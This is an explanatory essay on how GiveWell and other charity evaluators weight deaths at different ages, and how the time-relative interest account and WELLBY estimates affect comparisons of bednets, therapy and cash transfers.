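Respondents favoured young children, although GiveWell had thought they might put adults first because families depend on them. GiveWell was wary of the numbers. Only about 34% of respondents could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000. In earlier pilots, people offered a vaccine thirty times as effective would pay only about twice as much for it. In the choices between programmes, 38% always saved the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers, and these answers greatly raised the average. One method implied that people over 40 had negative value to their communities.

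GiveWell settled on a weight of 100 for both a child's death and an adult's. This doubled the weight of a child's death and removed the preference for adults, but did not adopt the respondents' preference for children. The survey had no separate question about newborns, so it couldn't inform the weight for their deaths. At the time, GiveWell was using 70 for a newborn's death from syphilis.

### The 2020 blend and the present weights

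To get figures for narrower age groups, GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors in 2020 how they would trade off deaths at different ages. It gave the donors' answers 60% of the weight, years of life lost 30%, and the 2018 weights of one staff member, James Snowden, 10%, according to a memo first written for staff (GiveWell 2020). GiveWell used Snowden's weights to represent those of the whole staff because they were near the median. It used years of life lost partly as a substitute for the Ghana and Kenya survey, whose results by age were too erratic to use directly. For example, respondents had valued children of seven and eight far above those of six and nine.

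GiveWell counted the donors' answers most heavily, mainly because their curve seemed the most plausible. It rose gradually from pregnancy through early childhood, whereas a curve based on years of life lost jumps from zero to its maximum at birth. For stillbirths, GiveWell had only the donors' answers, which gave a weight of 33.4 for a death one month before birth. GiveWell was least sure of the figures for stillbirths and very young children, and said it might revisit them if a grant depended on them. It then scaled the curve so that the weights for malaria deaths under five and malaria deaths at older ages averaged 100.

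GiveWell (2025) gives 84 for a newborn's death, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. The page was last updated in July 2025, and GiveWell does not appear to have changed these figures in 2026. The table below compares them with the Global Burden of Disease figures, with a death between five and nine set to 100 in each column.

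| Age at death | Original age weights and discount | 2010 edition | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month before birth | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Newborn | 89 | 109 | 63 |
| 1–4 | 94 | 106 | 95 |
| 5–9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 (40–44 in the study) | 59 | 56 | 64 |
| Over 80 (80–84 in the study) | 8 | 12 | 9 |

The columns differ most for newborns. GiveWell values preventing a newborn's death slightly less than preventing a 40-year-old's, while the 2010 edition of the study gives a newborn's death almost twice the weight of a 40-year-old's.

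### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $300,000 for IDinsight to review the evidence on such preferences and test new ways of asking about them. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March 2025, followed by larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India, in May and June. The main worry was hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they would do. Interviewers asked respondents to explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, warned them about the bias, and asked how certain they were. They also tried a scoring system designed to reward honest answers and a format in which people predict what others would choose.

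None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would choose saving one more child over giving cash, no matter how many extra people received the cash. IDinsight could not tell whether these respondents held a firm moral conviction or were refusing to take part in the exercise. It recommended keeping the 2019 method of asking what people would pay to reduce a risk. The pilots also covered anaemia and family planning, where refusals were common too. The pilots did not revisit the comparison between newborns and older people, so the donors remain GiveWell's main source for that part of the curve.

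### Whether GiveWell uses TRIA

GiveWell's weights are gradualist, since they rise from late pregnancy to the age of five, and writers in effective altruism often say that GiveWell uses TRIA. But 30% of the blend is years of life lost, the measure used in the life comparative account. Most of the rest comes from donors, who may have been thinking about infant minds, grieving parents or something else. GiveWell calls its approach the product of "ad hoc" projects and practical adjustments, without a clear rationale behind it.

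One way to test the claim is to calculate the strength of psychological ties that GiveWell's weights imply. On the 2010 figures, a child who dies between five and nine loses about 79 years, so a weight of 134 comes to 1.7 per year. If ties to the future are complete by that age, as Millum thinks, the 86 years a newborn loses would have a weight of 146 without a discount. GiveWell's weight of 84 then implies a tie of about 0.57. A tie of 0.1, which is closer to McMahan's description of infants, would give a newborn's death a weight of about 15, near GiveWell's figure for someone over 80. GiveWell therefore discounts newborn deaths much less than McMahan's description would suggest.

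Other parts of the curve also fit TRIA badly. The weight rises from 33.4 a month before birth to 84 for a newborn, although the mind changes little in that time. At 40, the same calculation gives a tie of 1.14, which is more than complete, so either ties continue to strengthen after the age of nine or something else is raising the figure. GiveWell suggests that people between about 10 and 60, and especially between 20 and 40, get extra weight because they are the most likely to have dependants. TRIA leaves out the harm a death does to other people. GiveWell doesn't count grief separately, and a staff member said in a reply to a comment on the 2025 blog post that it is hard to know how far respondents had included it.

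The weights show that a funder can rank the deaths of newborns and older children much as TRIA does without accepting the theory. They therefore can't show that TRIA is right, and an objection to TRIA doesn't automatically refute them.

### Open Philanthropy adopts the weights

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, adopted GiveWell's age weights in 2021. It had previously used the Global Burden of Disease figures for some grants and GiveWell's for others. To convert a death into DALYs, it began dividing GiveWell's weight for the death by 2.3, GiveWell's weight for a year of healthy life. A malaria death under age five came to about 51 DALYs and an adult malaria death to about 32. For the under-five death, counting a Kenyan child's remaining life expectancy would have given 68 DALYs, and the Global Burden of Disease method would have given more than 84.

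Its reasons for adopting GiveWell's weights were mostly practical. Most of its life-saving grants went through GiveWell, so different weights would not have matched how it spent its money. It also trusted GiveWell's deliberations. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence for the curve, because both organisations relied heavily on the same 70 or so donors.

### Equal concern

Age weights seem to conflict with the principle that everyone matters equally. The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson raised this objection to the original DALY in 1997, arguing that a year of life has equal value whoever lives it. Murray and Arnab Acharya replied that everyone can expect to pass through every age, so age weights, unlike weights for race or sex, do not favour one group of people over another. This reply is less convincing for newborns who die, because they never reach the ages that the weights favour.

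A defender of TRIA can also reply that equal concern means giving equal weight to equal interests. If a baby has a weaker interest in its future, giving that interest less weight does not treat the baby as less important. Critics suspect that this reasoning would excuse any prejudice, since one could also invent "citizenship-relative interests" to discount the lives of foreigners. But being foreign does not change how much a person's future matters to her, whereas McMahan argues that having weak psychological ties to that future does. The reply therefore depends on his argument about those ties.

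The objection is stronger against the original age weights, which applied to illness as well as death, so a year of illness at age three counted for less than the same year at 25. TRIA doesn't discount a child's present suffering, because a child in pain now is fully connected to herself now. GiveWell likewise uses 2.3 for a year of healthy life lost to disability at any age. But this raises Millum's puzzle about disability and death again. Before any discount for time, a condition that removed 70% of a person's health for 60 years would score 97, more than the 84 for a newborn's death.

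### Gene therapy for infants

Wilkinson (2026), in *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, applies time-relative interests to another case, gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. This genetic disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Infants with type 1 usually die within a year without treatment, and the rarer type 0 causes weakness in the womb and death soon after birth. One gene therapy costs about $2 million per patient. Britain funds it for most infants with type 1 but not for those with type 0, because there is little evidence for treating them and they would probably benefit less.

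Many health systems give extra weight to patients who are worse off, an idea that Parfit defended. If "worse off" refers to a person's whole life, the shortest lives come first, and embryos might outrank sick children. If it refers only to the present moment, a patient's recent suffering and bleak prospects don't count. Wilkinson proposes "time-relative priority", which is based on how badly off people are now and in the periods to which they have strong psychological ties. A five-year-old with a fatal illness would then have a stronger claim to priority than a newborn with one, other things being equal.

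Wilkinson applies the discount only to this extra priority, not to the benefit of treatment, which is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. If a treatment would give a newborn and a five-year-old ten QALYs each, both gains count as ten, whereas McMahan's formula would count the newborn's gain as less. Infants with type 0 are sicker than older infants with the disease but have a weaker stake in living, so the two considerations have to be balanced. Wilkinson concludes that Britain's policy on type 0 might stay as it is, though severity should still receive some extra weight.

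## Bednets, cash and therapy compared under the account

### The 2016 exchange over bednets

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), GiveWell's top recommendation in 2016, pays for insecticide-treated bednets. Most of the deaths it prevents are those of young children, which TRIA discounts heavily. In *Are You Sure You Want To Donate To The Against Malaria Foundation?* (2016), the philosopher Michael Plant went through the main views on the badness of death and argued that the case for AMF depends on a view that few donors had examined.

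AMF looks best on the life comparative account, since each child it saves gains decades of life. But Plant suggested that a donor who holds that view should consider funding research into longer lifespans, because one extra year for eight billion people adds as many years of life as 35 extra years for about 228 million. On TRIA the donor has to reduce the estimate of AMF's benefit, and Plant could not say whether to halve it or divide it by fifty. On Epicureanism only the losses to the bereaved count. Total utilitarians have to ask whether parents whose child survives go on to have fewer children. Plant concluded that AMF was not obviously the best choice on any of these views.

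A week later Ajeya Cotra replied in GiveWell's *AMF and Population Ethics*. She pointed out that GiveWell's staff had already cut the value they placed on preventing a young child's death, from about 35 DALYs to 8. They also expected about 37% of AMF's benefit to come from preventing deaths under five, 36% from preventing later deaths, and 27% from raising the future incomes of children who avoid malaria. A donor who gave no weight to young children's deaths would therefore lower their estimate of AMF's cost-effectiveness by only 37%.

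The figure is only 37% because the staff had already discounted young children's deaths. If they had kept the figure of 35 DALYs and changed nothing else, preventing those deaths would have accounted for about 70% of the benefit. Cotra's own value was 4 DALYs, which, combined with her other judgements, made AMF about as cost-effective as giving people cash.

### Measuring a death in WELLBYs

Neither Plant nor Cotra gave a formula for TRIA, although Cotra mentioned that GiveWell's spreadsheet contained some calculations explicitly based on it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) gave one and used it to value a young child's death. The Institute, where Plant went on to work, evaluates charities by how much they change people's ratings of their own lives. Its unit is the WELLBY, one point on a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Therapy that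 raises someone from 4 to 5 for two years creates two WELLBYs.

Valuing an extra year of life also requires a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which being alive is neither good nor bad for a person. An extra year at a life satisfaction of 6 is worth six WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but one if it is 5. The neutral point does not affect the value of therapy or cash, which improve years that people would have lived anyway.

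Nobody knows where the neutral point lies on the life satisfaction scale. If it is 0, no one who answers the question can have a life that is bad for them, but if it is 5, much of the world's population has such a life. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3, yet 90% of Rwandans call themselves happy or very happy. Researchers have asked few people directly where the neutral point is. A British survey of 75 people put it at about 2, and a survey of 70 people in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.56.

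The method also implies that saving a contented person does more good than saving a miserable one, which many people find objectionable. Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) reply in *The elephant in the bednet* that the two people have equal worth but would not benefit equally. Anyone who would rather save a person in their twenties than one in their seventies already takes the size of the benefit into account, and Plant and colleagues argue that this size depends on the quality of the remaining years as much as on their number. The reply is consistent, but it means that a death in a poor country usually counts for less than one in a rich country, because life satisfaction is lower in poor countries.

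### The age of full connectedness

In both reports, the loss from a death is

(life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life lost × TRIA discount.

The discount is *r* in Ehlert's formula, the strength of the victim's ties to the future. It rises in a straight line from 0 at three months before birth to 1 at the age of full connectedness, after which it no longer reduces the loss. In 2020 the Happier Lives Institute used a range of 10 to 21 for that age. With the discount, preventing the death of a child under five was worth 33 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, compared with 154 times without it. GiveWell was using a value of 100 times.

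In the 2022 report, Plant and colleagues tried ages of 5, 15 and 25. Consider a five-year-old who would otherwise live another 65 years. The loss counts as 65 years if full connectedness comes at 5, about 21 if it comes at 15, and about 12 if it comes at 25. A 40-year-old with 30 years left loses 30 in every case. If both would have been equally satisfied with life, the comparison comes out as follows:

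| Basis | Five-year-old | 40-year-old | Child-to-adult ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full connectedness at 5 | 65 years | 30 years | 2.2 |
| Full connectedness at 15 | 21 years | 30 years | 0.7 |
| Full connectedness at 25 | 12 years | 30 years | 0.4 |
| GiveWell's present weights | 134 | 86 | 1.56 |

Two people who accept TRIA can therefore disagree about whether the child's death or the adult's is worse. Assuming that people reach full connectedness at about age seven would reproduce GiveWell's ratio, although GiveWell derived its weights differently.

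That match doesn't extend to newborns. With full connectedness at seven, the straight line gives a newborn a discount factor of about 0.03, so a loss of 70 years counts as little more than two. GiveWell's weight for a newborn's death, however, is more than 60% of its weight for the death of a child aged five to nine. A value near zero at birth fits McMahan's description of infants, but he thinks the badness of death rises sharply soon after birth, which a straight line cannot represent. The difference matters for bednets because malaria kills many children in their first few years.

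### The 2022 results

Plant and colleagues compared AMF with two charities that mainly improve lives. StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy, and GiveDirectly gives cash to people in extreme poverty. The researchers estimated that $1,000 creates 77 WELLBYs through StrongMinds and 8 through GiveDirectly.

The estimate for AMF uses GiveWell's figure of about $3,000 per death prevented. The average person who dies of malaria is 20, and the estimate assumes that this person would otherwise have lived to 70 with a life satisfaction of 4.95. With a neutral point of 0 and no discount, preventing the death is worth 50 × 4.95, or about 247 WELLBYs, which is 83 per $1,000. The estimate adds about 4 for higher incomes later in life and about 2 for the grief spared to families, for a total of 90.

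To apply TRIA, they split the deaths into two groups. Children under five account for 58% of malaria deaths and die at an average age of 1.5. The rest die at an average age of 46, so the discount does not affect them. The table shows AMF's total WELLBYs per $1,000:

| View of death | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Life comparative account | 90 | 6 |
| TRIA, full connectedness at 5 | 56 | 6 |
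| TRIA, full connectedness at 25 | 44 | 6 |
| Epicureanism | 7 | 7 |

With a neutral point of 0, the discount lowers AMF's total by 34 to 45 WELLBYs, whereas moving the neutral point from 0 to 5 lowers it by 84 even without the discount. At 5, the people AMF saves have lives just below neutral, so saving them counts as a very slight harm and nearly all of AMF's value comes from income and grief. The discount then raises AMF's total by a fraction of a WELLBY, because it shrinks that harm. A donor undecided about both the discount and the neutral point can therefore expect the neutral point to make the larger difference over this range.

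AMF beats StrongMinds only on the life comparative account, and only if the neutral point is below about 0.75. In Plant and colleagues' published TRIA cases, StrongMinds beats AMF by a factor of 1.1 to 12.5. The 1.1 depends on GiveWell's estimate of how much preventing malaria raises incomes, which is worth 17 WELLBYs instead of 4. With the lower estimate, the smallest factor is 1.4. The small lead also depends on considering only ages of five and above for full connectedness. By the same method, full connectedness at two would give AMF 78 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 0, about level with StrongMinds.

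These figures probably understate the effect of the discount. The published totals match a calculation in which every death takes away 50 years of life and 58% of deaths are discounted. But if people would otherwise live to 70, a child who dies at 1.5 loses 68.5 years and an adult who dies at 46 loses 24, so young children account for about 80% of the years lost. Applying the discount to those years gives AMF about 43 WELLBYs instead of 56 with full connectedness at 5, and 27 instead of 44 with full connectedness at 25. Plant and colleagues report that simulating the full spread of ages did not significantly change their results, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages they give. The correction leaves AMF between therapy and cash when the neutral point is 0, but widens StrongMinds' lead over it.

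### Later estimates

The estimate for therapy has since fallen by almost half. GiveWell (2023) reviewed the Institute's case for StrongMinds and gave a revised estimate that therapy improves well-being about twice as much per dollar as cash, compared with the Institute's estimate at the time of about eight times. Twice the 2022 figure for cash would be 16 WELLBYs per $1,000. That is well below AMF's total, even after the correction for lost years, under either version of TRIA with a neutral point of 0.

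Later in 2023 the Happier Lives Institute substantially revised its analysis of StrongMinds. It still recommended the charity and added AMF as a second top charity. A further revision, *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024), estimated that StrongMinds produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 49 for Friendship Bench, another therapy charity, and 7.55 for GiveDirectly. The institute's *Charity evaluations* page still gives these figures. It puts the cost of treating one person through StrongMinds at about $45 and the benefit at 1.8 WELLBYs, and rates the quality of the evidence as low to moderate.

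On these estimates, therapy is still about five times as cost-effective as cash, but it may no longer be more cost-effective than bednets. If AMF's 2022 figures still held, AMF would be more cost-effective than StrongMinds on the life comparative account at any neutral point below about 2.9. With a neutral point of 0, AMF would also be ahead under TRIA on the published totals of 56 and 44. On the corrected totals, it would be slightly ahead if full connectedness is reached at age 5 (43) and clearly behind if it is reached at age 25 (27).

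AMF's figures are out of date too. GiveWell now says that African children under five account for about 70% of malaria deaths, not 58%, so the choice of discount matters more than it did in the 2022 calculation. Large grants depend on such comparisons. GiveWell's largest so far is $276 million for AMF to distribute nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, tested the Institute's model of AMF when deciding whether to rely on the Institute's recommendations. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) describes rerunning the model with assumptions the Institute had since used for Taimaka, a charity that treats acute malnutrition. With these assumptions, AMF was about as cost-effective as the Institute's top charities, though the estimate was highly uncertain. Giving What We Can decided not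 to rely on the Institute yet and called the decision unusually difficult.

AMF rose in this test because the newer assumptions gave more value to how preventing malaria improves later life. Those benefits count in full whatever one thinks about death, so even an Epicurean could have reason to support bednets.

The Happier Lives Institute accepted that its assumptions had been inconsistent and said it would revisit AMF, but it doubted that the benefits were so large. The evidence comes from two studies of mid-twentieth-century campaigns against malaria in the United States and India, which found that incomes rose by roughly 2% for each year of malaria avoided. Nobody has directly measured the long-run effect of early malaria on life satisfaction. The Institute also questioned whether a 1% rise in income over 40 years does as much for well-being as a 40% rise for one year, because people may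 barely notice the smaller change. Its current list of estimates does not include AMF, so it has no up-to-date replacement for its 2022 ranking of therapy above bednets.

### Giving while unsure about TRIA

Few donors will be certain about TRIA, and Plant and colleagues describe three ways to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a donor accepts the published 2022 figures and a neutral point of 0, and is 60% confident in the life comparative account and 40% confident in TRIA with full connectedness at age 25.

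Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, she acts on the view she finds most likely. That is the life comparative account, so she gives everything to AMF, which scores 90 against StrongMinds' 77. The rule gives no weight to her doubts. Its answer can also change if she divides a view into versions. Someone who is 40% confident in the life comparative account and 20% confident in each of three versions of TRIA would have to follow the life comparative account, even though she is 60% confident in TRIA overall.

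Another rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness by averaging each charity's value across the views, weighted by her confidence in them. AMF's average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 44, or about 72, so she gives everything to StrongMinds. She would need to be about 72% confident in the life comparative account before AMF had the higher average. Averaging across moral theories is often difficult because they may have no common scale. It is easier here because both views assign the same loss to an adult's death and differ only about the young.

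Under worldview diversification, she divides her money among the views in proportion to her confidence in each, and spends each share on the charity that is best on that view. She gives 60% to AMF and 40% to StrongMinds. Her doubts about TRIA then affect how much each charity receives, even when they are too weak to change which one has the higher average.

If StrongMinds produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 instead of 77, AMF does better under both views on the published figures, so she would give everything to AMF under all three rules. With the corrected total of 27 for TRIA, therapy would still get money only under worldview diversification. But this assumes that she is sure about the neutral point. AMF's value falls linearly as the neutral point rises, so if she thinks 0 and 5 are equally likely, AMF's average value is the same as its value at 2.5. AMF's published figures then average about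 39 WELLBYs per $1,000, almost the same as StrongMinds.
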